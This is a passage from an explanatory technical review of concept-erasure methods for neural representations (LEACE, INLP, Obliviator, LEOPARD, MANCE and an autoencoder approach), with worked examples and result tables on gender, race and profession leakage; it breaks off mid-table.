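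More flexible probes can still recover the concept. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem to polynomials. A polynomial predictor of degree N can't beat a constant if every product of up to N entries has the same average in each group. In the example, u² averages 0.36 in both groups, so quadratic probes fail too. But u³ averages −0.576 when z = +1 and +0.576 when z = −1. A cubic polynomial can pass through any four points, so it can recover z exactly.

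### The concept within each main-task class

Guessing z from the sign of u is imputation, because it uses only y, which the model has to keep. Recovering z exactly is conditional leakage, because it separates cases with the same y. Among the cases with y = +1, u is 0.2 when z = +1 and 1.8 when z = −1, so even a linear probe can separate them.

He and colleagues prove that this happens to some degree whenever the task and the concept are correlated and a linearly guarded representation still carries a linear signal of the task. A linear signal of the concept must then remain within at least one task class. This is because the covariance between representation and concept has two parts, one between task classes and one within them. In the example, cases with y = +1 have higher values of u and usually have z = +1, so the part between classes is +0.288. LEACE makes the total zero, so the part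 within classes must be −0.288. The result also applies to SPLINCE, a variant that preserves the covariance with the task label.

The linear leakage they measured was modest. Their main medical test used chest x-rays, with a collapsed lung as the task and the presence of a chest tube as the concept. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random case with the concept above a random case without it, so guessing scores 0.5. In the main experiment, they fitted LEACE and the probes on different patients, and logistic regression with access to the diagnosis scored 0.606 within the diagnosis groups. Some of that leakage could have arisen because the guarantee holds only roughly for new patients. In a follow-up analysis, they therefore fitted LEACE to the same representations they then probed, so that the guarantee held exactly. Logistic regression still scored 0.564 and 0.530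 within the two groups. They also tested photographs of celebrities, using attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones as tasks and concepts. There, the same kind of probe averaged 0.579 for one image model, and 0.619 where task and concept were most strongly correlated.

A standard test of linear erasure would miss this leakage because it pools all the task classes. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) fits a separate linear probe within each class, as well as a nonlinear probe. The paper describes its main results as comparisons at equal linear leakage rather than guarantees of complete removal.

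### New data and later classifiers

The guarantee is also exact only on the sample used to fit LEACE. LEACE makes the group means equal in that sample, so a fully trained linear probe must score exactly 0.5 there, and testing one on it provides no evidence about the method. On new data the means will differ slightly. He et al. show that the squared difference grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples. On new celebrity photographs, linear probes scored between 0.538 and 0.554 across four image models.

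More data doesn't help if the correlation changes. Suppose someone fits LEACE while y and z agree 90% of the time and then applies it where they are independent. The edit now subtracts too much, and the covariance between u and z becomes −0.8. A rule that predicts z = −1 when u exceeds 1, and z = +1 otherwise, is right 75% of the time. Something similar could happen if a team fits LEACE to web biographies, where most surgeons are men, and then uses it on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

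A classifier with several classes can reveal a concept even after the concept has been linearly erased from the representation. Elazar and colleagues assumed that a final linear layer couldn't recover the erased concept, but Ravfogel and colleagues point out that such a classifier computes a linear score for each class and then picks the highest, and picking the highest is not a linear step. In their example, two groups occupy alternate quadrants of a plane. No straight line separates the groups, but a four-way classifier can identify the quadrant, which reveals the group.

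To test this on Bias in Bios, they removed gender from BERT's representations with RLACE, an earlier linear method. They then trained two linear classifiers in sequence to recover it, giving the second only the first's output class. With four to eight intermediate classes, the pair recovered almost all the gender information. When they instead trained the first classifier to distinguish between two professions, its outputs contained very little information about gender, so this kind of recovery takes deliberate effort.

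For such two-way choices, Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that a classifier's answers can't leak more than the representation does, but their proof assumes that the erasure holds against thresholded predictors. LEACE does not meet this assumption in the four-value example, where a classifier that predicts y perfectly also reveals z 90% of the time.

### Erasing a concept at every layer

To erase concepts from whole networks, Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE to the input of every layer, a procedure they call *concept scrubbing*. They fit LEACE at the first layer, pass the edited representations to the next layer, fit it again there, and continue through the last layer. Fitting all layers before making any edits could fail because each edit changes the inputs to later layers. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) uses this procedure to study gender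 in speech recognition models.

The original experiment scrubbed parts of speech from seven language models, three LLaMA models from Meta and four Pythia models from EleutherAI. The researchers fitted the edits on about 4.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) labeled by an automatic tagger. They then measured how well each model predicted new text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. For comparison, they also removed random subspaces with the same number of dimensions and tried SAL, an older method that makes the group means equal without whitening. The last row of the table gives the score of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

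| Edit | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random subspace | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. They probably do, but we can't work out how heavily from the table. LEACE and SAL both remove all the linear information about parts of speech, yet SAL did much more harm, so at least part of that harm had a cause other than the loss of parts of speech. The same must be true of LEACE, because after scrubbing, the two largest Pythia models predicted text worse than token frequencies alone, which take no account of context, and losing parts of speech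 can't explain that. The random edits are also a weak comparison, because they match LEACE in the number of dimensions removed but not in how far they move the representations. At some layers, LEACE made the representations grow until the model produced invalid output, and the researchers had to blend in an orthogonal projection to prevent it.

### Is linear erasure enough in a deep network?

Belrose and colleagues stopped at linear erasure for two reasons, only the first of which bears on whether it is enough. First, interpretability research has often found concepts encoded in linear subspaces, which suggested that deep networks might not need nonlinear erasure. Second, they thought it intractable to stop every nonlinear predictor from recovering a concept without ruining the representation. Erasers based on kernel methods had failed to protect against kernels other than their own, and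 in the worst case a network could encode a concept like an encrypted message.

Some evidence supports it, at least for the information a trained network uses. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) scrubbed grammatical information from models trained for translation and for semantic parsing, which turns sentences into logical formulas. It concludes that most of the grammatical information these models used was linear. The models became only slightly worse at translating single words, which requires no grammar. Karvonen and Marks's success with hiring decisions suggests the same, since they too edited along linear directions at every layer.

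However, the grammar study used a linear probe to confirm that the information was gone, and LEACE is designed to make linear probes fail. The study shows that the models needed the linear information, but it does not rule out that nonlinear information remained.

The experiment by He and colleagues on celebrity photographs is a more direct test. It used representations from four trained image models, where one would expect to find linear concepts. After LEACE, a small neural network recovered the erased attribute from new photographs with an AUROC between 0.863 and 0.903. Within task classes, it kept 91.5% to 97.3% of its advantage over chance from before erasure.

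The four-value example shows that a concept can be encoded linearly before the edit and still be readable by nonlinear probes afterwards. y and z start out in separate entries. LEACE then mixes them into a single number, from which a cubic probe can recover z but a linear probe can't.

Belrose and colleagues left open whether a network trained under such an edit would learn to get around it. Quirke and Belrose came close to testing this by training image classifiers from scratch on photographs from which LEACE had removed the linear information about the classes. They measured how hard the classes were to learn by description length, which adds up a network's loss as it receives more training data. Description length rose by 19% for a simple feedforward network, 17% for LeNet, an early image network, and 10% for Swin, a more modern one. For ConvNeXt, also modern, the rise was only 2%, within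 the margin of error. All four networks still learned the classes. Photographs are a hard case for LEACE because most of the information in pixels that distinguishes a ship from a dog is nonlinear. Still, Quirke and Belrose recommend LEACE only as a reliable way to make features harder to learn, which is a much weaker claim than perfect erasure.

Equalizing the variances and covariances of the classes, as well as their means, had the opposite of the intended effect for some networks. ConvNeXt's description length fell from 5.09 to 1.67, which means the classes became far easier to learn. The method transforms each class differently, so the transformation can identify the class. EleutherAI gives a similar warning about Oracle LEACE, a version that uses each example's concept label while editing it. If a representation contained only y from the four-value example, it would predict z with 90%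 accuracy. Oracle LEACE would turn it into y − 0.8z, which reveals z exactly. Ordinary LEACE can't add information this way because it applies the same formula to every example without using the label. Two variants of *MANCE* apply ordinary LEACE first, then repeatedly train nonlinear classifiers to find the information it left behind.

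## How much can nonlinear classifiers still recover, and what does it cost to stop them?

An edit can stop every linear probe from recovering a concept and still leave it fully recoverable by a nonlinear one, so the stronger goal is *statistical independence*. C denotes the concept, X the original representation and X′ the edited one. X′ is independent of C if its whole distribution is the same in every group, so that each possible value is as common among men, for example, as among women. Linear guardedness requires only that the groups have equal averages. Under independence, the mutual information I(X′;C) is zero, and no probe of any kind can predict C from X′ better than a constant guess. The later layers of the network can't either, because they compute everything from X′.

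### How much information has to go

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury et al., 2025) derives how much information about X can survive an edit that makes X′ independent of C. The paper measures this by I(X′;X), which it calls utility. It assumes that the edit uses X but not the label C, that there are finitely many possible representations, and that each representation occurs in only one group, so X determines C. Under these assumptions, some information can survive perfect erasure whenever there are more possible representations than concept values, as in any realistic network.

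The upper limit on utility follows from an identity:

> I(X′;X) = I(X′;C) + I(X′;X | C) − I(X′;C | X)

The first term on the right is zero because the erasure is perfect, and the last is zero because the edit uses only X. The middle term is at most H(X | C), the average number of bits needed to identify a representation when its group is known. Since X determines C, that bound equals H(X) − H(C), so a perfect edit loses at least H(C) bits. For a concept with two values, H(C) is at most one bit.

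Suppose there are four equally likely representations, x₁ and x₂ for men and x₃ and x₄ for women. X then carries two bits. An edit that maps x₁ and x₃ to one value and x₂ and x₄ to another keeps one bit and reveals nothing about gender. This works because the two groups have the same list of probabilities, attached to different representations. If the lists differ, the edit has to randomize some of its outputs to make the groups match, which loses more information.

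For partial erasure, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use the *erasure funnel* ε(u), the smallest leakage I(X′;C) possible for an edit that keeps at least u bits about X. It lies between two lines:

> max(0, u − H(X | C)) ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(X;C) / H(X)

In the example, an edit can keep up to one bit without leaking anything. If it keeps 1.5 bits, it must leak at least 0.5 bits. The upper line, at 0.75 bits here, shows the leakage from a crude strategy that keeps the whole representation in a fixed share of cases and blanks it in the rest.

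Losing one bit of utility can still greatly reduce accuracy on the main task, because utility in this sense does not measure that accuracy. In the four-value example where a task label y and a concept z agree 90% of the time, an edit can reach the limit by keeping only whether y and z agree. That information is independent of z, and anyone who is then told z can reconstruct the original representation. But it is also independent of y, so accuracy on the main task falls to 50%. Another edit could raise accuracy to 60% at most, because any predictor whose output is independent of z must predict y = +1 equally often for both values of z, while the true shares are 90% and 10%.

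Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also built an erasure method from their analysis. On synthetic data with matching groups, it reached the theoretical limit. On word embeddings and OpenAI's text embeddings, it leaked less than earlier methods, but perfect erasure was no longer guaranteed because they had to estimate the distributions from samples.

### Obliviator

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, by Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, presents a method that tries to remove nonlinear dependence directly. It relies on a measure called the *Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion*, or HSIC. LEACE makes the covariance between the concept and each entry of the representation zero. HSIC does the same job for curved relationships, by adding up the squared covariances between smooth functions of the representation and functions of the concept. For n examples, the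 estimate is

> HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH).

K is a table of how similar each pair of examples' representations are, L is a table of how similar their concept labels are, and H subtracts averages. HSIC is large if people of the same gender have unusually similar representations. With a suitable measure of similarity, such as a Gaussian function of distance, the true value of HSIC is zero only if the representation and the concept are independent.

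Earlier methods based on similarity functions, called kernels, moved the representations into a space of nonlinear functions and then erased the concept linearly there. A probe could still use patterns that were nonlinear in the new space. Obliviator instead alternates two steps:

1. **Train an encoder.** A small neural network transforms the representations. Its training lowers their HSIC with the concept while keeping their HSIC high with the original representations, with the input to the current round and, if available, with the main-task labels.
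2. **Realign the result.** An eigenvalue calculation finds the smooth functions of the encoder's output that covary most with the things to be preserved, among those with zero covariance with the concept. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

The second step strengthens useful but weakly visible information that the encoder might otherwise discard. Training a single encoder without these rounds lowered accuracy on both gender and profession at first, but accuracy then oscillated without reaching full erasure.

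After each round, they trained new classifiers to predict the concept and the main-task label. Plotting one accuracy against the other gives a *utility–erasure trade-off curve*, which shows how much main-task accuracy is lost with each further reduction in leakage. They recorded the best concept accuracy among three neural networks and seven support vector machines, another kind of nonlinear classifier. Testing both kinds mattered because, with a single four-layer encoder, the neural networks did no better than chance at predicting gender, while a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. After the researchers applied the second step to the same representations, the neural networks did about as well, which suggests they had earlier failed to learn information that was already there.

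Akbari and colleagues compared Obliviator with five earlier methods on the biographies and on two tweet tasks, where the concept was race inferred from dialect. They used BERT both frozen and fine-tuned (trained further on the main task). The table shows how far above chance a probe could still predict the concept after the best earlier method.

| Main task | Concept | Fine-tuned BERT | Frozen BERT |
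|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a tweet mentions a user | Race | 12 points | 12 points |
| Sentiment of a tweet | Race | 13 points | 9 points |
| Profession | Gender | 14 points | 8 points |

Obliviator brought the probes close to chance in all six cases, but one of its fairness results is hard to reconcile with complete erasure. For each profession, the researchers compared the share of men and the share of women whom a classifier assigned to it. On frozen BERT representations, the average difference was 0.0204 before the edit and 0.0147 after. It would be about zero if the edited representations were independent of gender. Over 28 professions, the remaining differences add up to 0.41, so someone who saw only the predicted professions of equally many men and women could guess their gender with about 60% accuracy. Unless the measurement came from partway through the erasure, some gender information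 remained.

The trade-off between leakage and profession accuracy also varied between language models. It was similar for GPT-2 and BERT, while Llama 3.2 1B kept more profession accuracy at the same leakage. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model lost only a little profession accuracy when profession labels were available during erasure.

### Matching distributions with a projection

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, tried to achieve independence with a much simpler edit. Their method, LEOPARD, is an orthogonal projection. It keeps r dimensions of the representation and deletes the rest, as hard debiasing does with a single direction. Training chooses the dimensions that make the groups' distributions as alike as possible, as measured by the *maximum mean discrepancy*:

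> MMD² = (average similarity between two men) + (average similarity between two women) − 2 × (average similarity between a man and a woman)

With a Gaussian similarity function, this is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The best version first applies a form of LEACE, because approximately matching the distributions may still leave a strong linear signal.

LEOPARD assumes that all information about the concept lies in a linear subspace, and the subspace it finds is not guaranteed to contain all of it. When it kept 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions, probes predicted gender with 55.9% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common answer. Profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. Keeping only 50 dimensions lowered gender accuracy by another 1.8 points, to 54.1%, but it also lowered profession accuracy by another 11.4 points, to 54.1%.

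LEOPARD did worse on tweets. With 15 dimensions left, probes still predicted race with 57.2% accuracy, while sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods that transform representations nonlinearly, reduced race accuracy to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute the difference to LEOPARD's restriction to projections, which have to remove many dimensions when a concept is encoded nonlinearly.

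### Small steps among natural representations

*MANCE*, by Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, starts from the idea that the representations of real inputs occupy only a small, curved part of the available space. An edit that pushes a representation out of this region may damage many concepts at once. The method therefore restricts each step:

1. Train a nonlinear probe for the concept, and find the direction in which each representation would have to move to change the probe's prediction.
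2. Find the nearest unedited representations and keep only the part of that direction along which these neighbours vary.
3. Move the representation along what remains, by at most a tenth of its average distance to the neighbours.

MANCE repeats this 60 times and retrains the probe every eight rounds. The strongest variant, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes the two directions in which the groups' variances differ most. MANCE returns a vector of the original size, so researchers can put it back into the model, whereas Obliviator can change the number of dimensions.

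The three researchers tested 119 settings. Of these, 39 combine 13 language models with three concepts (gender, sycophancy and safety), and 80 involve attributes in photographs of celebrities. The table gives the average leakage on text, in points above chance, for three limits on how much accuracy could be lost on control concepts. The numbers in brackets are how many settings the method kept within each limit.

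| Method | Budget 1 point | Budget 3 points | Budget 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) | 18.6 (39) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) | 4.0 (39) |
| MANCE++ with unrestricted steps | 5.7 (20) | 9.8 (30) | 10.0 (32) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) | 0.0 (38) |

The third row is the best evidence for the idea, because that version used the same preprocessing and training loop but could move in any direction. MANCE++ had its largest advantage over Obliviator for gender, where the control concept was profession. With a budget of five points, MANCE++ brought a probe to chance for 12 of the 13 language models, while Obliviator did so for none.

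The zeros in the table are optimistic estimates of leakage. Avitan and colleagues picked the best round using the same test data they used to report the result. Each text setting had 2,400 test examples, so a probe's accuracy varies by about one point through luck, and choosing among 60 rounds will tend to find one where the accuracy looks like chance. They also measured leakage only with small neural networks, the kind of probe that had missed gender in the single-encoder test of Obliviator. Another problem with the comparison is that a second table in the paper shows Obliviator within the one-point budget in only 13 of the 39 settings, with no leakage in those. The researchers describe their results as measurements under a fixed type of probe and don't claim to guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable.

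### An autoencoder that receives the concept separately

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, come closest to a guarantee. They train an encoder e that turns X into X′ and a decoder d that rebuilds X from X′ and the concept label. Because the decoder gets the label separately, the encoder has no need to keep it. The training loss has two parts:

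> loss = average squared error of d(X′, C) + λ × HSIC(X′, C)

The first part preserves information, the second removes the concept, and λ sets the balance between them. The trained decoder can also convert a representation from one concept value to another, given the other label.

If X can be reconstructed perfectly from X′ and C, and X′ is independent of C, the edit is optimal in the sense of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues. Independence gives I(X′;X) = H(X | C) − H(X | X′, C), and perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero, so the utility I(X′;X) reaches its maximum, H(X | C). The proof assumes that each representation is generated by the concept and an independent factor U, which holds everything else. When reconstruction is imperfect, a further result bounds the error in recovering U, provided that small changes in X correspond to small changes in U.

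These results describe what follows if training succeeds, but don't guarantee that it will. The result for imperfect reconstruction covers only preservation, not how much of the concept remains. Even perfect success would not protect the main task. In the four-value example, U is whether y and z agree. U is independent of z, and together with z it reconstructs everything, so an encoder that kept only U would satisfy the theorem but lose y completely.

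In practice, the autoencoder preserved performance on the main task better than competing methods. The next table compares methods on frozen BERT representations of the biographies. The Obliviator and autoencoder figures are approximate and come from Simai and colleagues, while Saillenfest and Lemberger measured the others.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.4% | 80.0% |
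| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | 56% | 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | 56% | 61% |
| Autoencoder, without profession labels | 56% | 74% |

None of these rows is quite at chance, and the two teams used different probes, so small differences mean little. The 13-point gap between the autoencoder and the better version of Obliviator is too large to dismiss on those grounds. The autoencoder also did better on other language models. With Llama, it kept about 81% profession accuracy, compared with 66% to 74% for Obliviator, but its gender accuracy was 63%, which is far from complete erasure.

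### Does the loss come from the world or from the model?

Some loss is unavoidable because profession helps to predict gender, but Akbari and colleagues argue that this is not the main reason for the losses they measured. All the language models read the same biographies, with the same correlation between gender and profession, yet DeepSeek's representations lost much less than BERT's. They conclude that the trade-off is "a diagnostic of the specific model's learned dependencies" and does not necessarily reflect a link in the real world.

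The first half of this argument is sound, since a fixed correlation cannot explain a difference between models. But the difference may be due as much to Obliviator as to the models. At a gender accuracy of 56% to 57%, the autoencoder kept 74% profession accuracy on BERT and 76% on DeepSeek, so most of BERT's apparent disadvantage disappears with a better erasure method. A trade-off curve shows how much one method preserved, which may be well below what the representation allows.

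One can also estimate how much accuracy must be lost because gender and profession are correlated. Before any edit, the profession classifier that Saillenfest and Lemberger trained on BERT representations was 79.5% accurate. The differences between the shares of men and women it assigned to each profession added up to 0.57. Reassigning 28.5% of the women, half of that sum, could give their predicted professions the same distribution as the men's, which would make the answers independent of gender. Women make up a little under half the dataset, so this changes about 13% of all answers. Even if every changed answer had been correct, accuracy would still be about 66%. Obliviator's 56% and 61% are therefore lower than the correlation requires, and the remaining loss must come from how the representations encode gender or from the method.

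This edit would keep only a predicted profession, so it is useless for representations that will be shared for unknown tasks. It also requires each person's gender, though a probe could predict that from the unedited representations with 99.4% accuracy.

The correlation still matters, and its effect is clearest where researchers control it. Akbari and colleagues varied how strongly race and sentiment were correlated in a set of tweets. In the 80% condition, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English. In the 50% condition, dialect and sentiment were unrelated. The table shows sentiment accuracy at successive stages of erasure.

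| Race accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Removing race lowered accuracy by less than one point when race was unrelated to sentiment and by almost fifteen when the correlation was strongest. Akbari and colleagues explain this as an estimation problem, in which a skewed sample gives a biased estimate of the true dependence. Their explanation is right if the edit will be used on balanced tweets. If those tweets have the same skew as the sample, the estimate is accurate and some loss is unavoidable. In the 80% condition, predictions that are independent of race can be right for at most 70% of tweets with that skew, however good the representation is.

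Simai and colleagues isolated the same effect in synthetic data, where a language model could not have caused the entanglement. They gradually increased the dependence between the concept and the rest of the content, which violates the assumption behind their theorem. Small amounts of dependence made both erasure and conversion slightly worse. The *MANCE* experiments on photographs are consistent with this. With a budget of three points, MANCE++ could erase all 40 attributes when the controls were the five attributes least correlated with the target, but only 34 when they were the five most correlated.

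Correlation in the data therefore limits how well any method can do, and the model and the method determine how far below that limit an edit falls. For profession and gender, current methods still differ by more than ten points at similar leakage, so a large loss on this task is not evidence that it was necessary.

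## Why does deleting one concept damage others correlated with it?

An erasure method that deletes the wrong directions can remove more of a correlated concept than the correlation in the data requires. The best-understood case is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the repeated-probe method that Elazar and colleagues used on BERT. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a probe for one concept tends to rely on features of another, so deleting what the probe uses damages both. Their result predates LEACE, and later methods avoid some of the damage they described.

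### How iterative nullspace projection works

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, designed INLP to learn from data which directions to delete, instead of taking them from hand-picked word pairs. A linear probe with weights w gives each representation x the score w·x. The probe's *nullspace* is the set of all vectors whose score is zero. INLP repeats three steps:

1. **Train** a linear probe to predict the concept from the current representations.
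2. **Project** every representation onto the probe's nullspace, x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w, so that the probe gives them all the same score.
3. **Test** whether a newly trained probe can still beat guessing the most common label. If it can, start another round with that probe.

For a concept with two values, each round of projection removes one dimension. An orthogonal projection is the smallest change that disables one probe, but a series of them is not necessarily the smallest change that disables every linear probe.

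Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word embeddings, labelling words male or female by their component along the he–she direction, as Gonen and Goldberg had. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, and the words no longer clustered by gender. Removing ten learned directions reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% for removing ten directions taken from pairs such as "mother" and "father". A small neural network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy. The edit did not seem to harm the meanings of words, and on one test the correlation between the embedding's similarities and human judgements rose from 0.373 to 0.489.

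The damage appears when the concept is correlated with a task. In the four-value example, the representation is (y, z) and the task label y agrees with the concept z 90% of the time. A fully trained probe for z uses only the second entry, so INLP's first round correctly deletes only that entry and leaves (y, 0). But a new probe can now predict z from y with 90% accuracy, so INLP runs a second round, which deletes y. Nothing is left, and accuracy on the task falls to 50%. LEACE instead leaves y − 0.8z, which always has the same sign as y.

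Ravfogel and colleagues knew that their guarantee covered only the dataset as a whole, and that gender might still be recoverable within a group such as nurses. In their classification experiments, they therefore trained each round's probe on examples from a single, randomly chosen task class. They also retrained the classifier's last layer after the edit. The table shows their results on the Bias in Bios biographies for three kinds of representation. The gap is the typical difference between how often the classifier correctly identified the profession of men and of women who had the same job.

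| Representation | Maximum rounds | Profession accuracy, before | After | Gap, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| Summed word vectors | 150 | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

In a second experiment, they varied the correlation between sentiment and race in tweets, as Akbari and colleagues later did. The ratio is the share of happy tweets in African American English. The gap here is how much more often the classifier recognised a sentiment correctly for one group than for the other.

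| Ratio | Sentiment accuracy, before | After | Gap, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Some of the lost accuracy came from using dialect to guess sentiment. This can raise a classifier's score at a ratio of 0.8, and a successful edit should prevent it. But a classifier that ignored race should be about 75% accurate at every ratio. Accuracy after INLP fell well below that at the two highest ratios, so INLP must also have removed information about sentiment.

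### Why a probe for gender relies on profession

When the gender features are weak, a probe uses profession to predict gender because this makes it more accurate. Kumar and colleagues proved that the probe can put weight on profession even when the gender features alone give 100% accuracy.

Their proof concerns *maximum-margin* classifiers. The *margin* is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example, and a maximum-margin classifier is the one whose boundary makes this distance as large as possible. The nearest examples are called *margin points*. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary if one trains it long enough on perfectly separable data, under mild conditions, so the analysis applies to common probes too. It makes three main assumptions:

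- **Separate features.** The representation is fixed and consists of task features and concept features in different entries.
- **Sufficient concept features.** A linear classifier can predict the concept perfectly from the concept features alone.
- **A correlation at the margin.** Consider the best classifier that uses only concept features. On its margin points, the task features alone would also separate the concept's two values.

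For simplicity, the proof also centres the representations on zero. The lemma then states that the maximum-margin probe for the concept gives nonzero weight to the task features.

An invented example with two features shows why. The profession feature p is +1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, and the gender feature g is positive for women and negative for men. Female nurses and male surgeons each make up 45% of the people, and female surgeons and male nurses each make up 5%. People in the two less common groups have values of g further from zero.

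| Person | p | g | Distance from boundary, using g only | Distance, using p + g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Male surgeon | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Female surgeon | −1 | +3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Male nurse | +1 | −3 | 3 | 1.41 |

A probe that uses only g classifies everyone correctly, with a margin of 1. Its margin points are the female nurses and male surgeons, among whom profession perfectly predicts gender. A probe that weights p and g equally also classifies everyone correctly, but its margin is 1.41, the largest possible. Training therefore favors the probe that relies on profession, even though profession doesn't improve its accuracy.

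The general proof tilts the boundary slightly. It multiplies the weights on the concept features by a number α just below 1 and adds a weight of relative size √(1 − α²) on the task features, which keeps the total length of the weights unchanged. For α = 0.99, the concept features lose 1% of their weight while the task features gain a weight of 14%. A small tilt moves the margin points further from the boundary, because the task features also point the right way on those points and their contribution outweighs the small loss from the concept features. Other examples may move closer, but they started further away, so they stay outside the original margin if the tilt is small enough. With only one concept feature, Kumar and colleagues prove that the correlation at the margin is also necessary. Without it, the maximum-margin probe uses the concept feature alone.

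The last assumption may be easier to satisfy than it sounds. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, some direction can separate almost any set of a few dozen points, however they are labeled. A probe could therefore pick up task features by accident, even when the task and the concept are unrelated in the data.

### What the projection does to the task

Once the probe relies on both concept and task features, deleting its direction changes both. Kumar and colleagues' theorem about INLP describes three kinds of damage. When the probe uses both kinds of features, the first projection mixes them, and no later projection can separate them. If the probe uses only task features, the projection damages those and leaves the concept untouched. Each effective projection also shortens the representations, so enough projections can reduce them to zero.

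In the example, projecting out the direction (1, 1) turns the profession feature into (p − g)/2. The next table compares this with the profession feature after LEACE, which is 0.6p − 0.4g. The last row adds a female nurse with a strong gender feature, a case too rare to affect either edit.

| Person | p before | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | +1 | 0 | +0.2 |
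| Male surgeon | −1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Female surgeon | −1 | −2 | −1.8 |
| Male nurse | +1 | +2 | +1.8 |
| Female nurse with g = +3 | +1 | −1 | −0.6 |

Before the edit, a classifier could read profession off the sign of p without using gender. After one round of INLP, the female nurses and male surgeons all have the same representation, so no classifier can tell them apart, and accuracy drops to 55% at best. The classifier now relies on gender, and it labels the nurse in the last row a surgeon because of her gender feature. Some gender information also remains, since only women have the value −2 and only men have +2. The next round removes that information and everything else in the representation.

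In this example, LEACE measures gender along the same direction but subtracts along the line between the two groups' averages. This preserves the sign of p for all four main groups, but it still misclassifies the last nurse and mixes gender into the profession feature.

Linear guardedness requires some mixing. Kumar and colleagues count a deletion as successful only if it leaves the task features intact. The ideal edit by that standard would set g to zero and keep p, but a linear probe could then predict gender from p with 90% accuracy. To make linear probes fail, an edit must also remove the correlation between p and gender, either by combining p with something else or by shrinking p to nothing. Kumar and colleagues' standard would allow what He and colleagues call imputation, the information about gender that profession itself reveals, whereas INLP and LEACE try to remove it.

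This disagreement about the goal explains only part of the damage. In the example, LEACE meets the stricter goal and still leaves profession readable for almost everyone, so the collapse under INLP comes from the directions it removes.

### Why an adversary does not solve the problem

Adversarial training also relies on a probe, the adversary. Kumar and colleagues analysed a simple version with a fixed representation, a trainable linear layer on top, and two linear classifiers that share the layer's output. One classifier predicts the task label and the other is the adversary.

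They compare a clean layer, which passes on only task features, with a layer that also passes on some of the concept. Under assumptions like those of the lemma, they construct a layer of the second kind that gives the task classifier a larger margin but leaves the adversary exactly as accurate as the clean layer does. The task loss favours this layer over the clean one and, with further assumptions about the margin points, so does the combined training objective.

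In one illustration, a model compresses a profession feature and a gender feature into a single number. Using profession alone gives 100% accuracy on profession and 50% on gender. Giving the gender feature a small weight as well yields the same accuracies but a larger margin for profession, so training selects that combination. The final classifier therefore depends on gender even though the adversary predicts gender no better than chance.

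Kumar and colleagues also question Elazar and Goldberg's evidence that adversarial training fails. They correctly argue that a new classifier finding race in the representation does not prove that the task classifier uses race. But because Elazar and Goldberg had balanced their data, their new classifiers found real leakage, whether or not the model relied on it.

### What happened to classifiers that never used the concept

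The theorems assume separate features and maximum-margin training. Real networks may not satisfy these assumptions, so Kumar and colleagues ran experiments without them. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on three real datasets, and used summed word vectors for an artificial dataset.

| Dataset | Main task | Concept to delete |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts another | Presence of a negation word such as "nobody" |
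| Twitter-PAN16 | Whether a tweet mentions another user | Author's gender |
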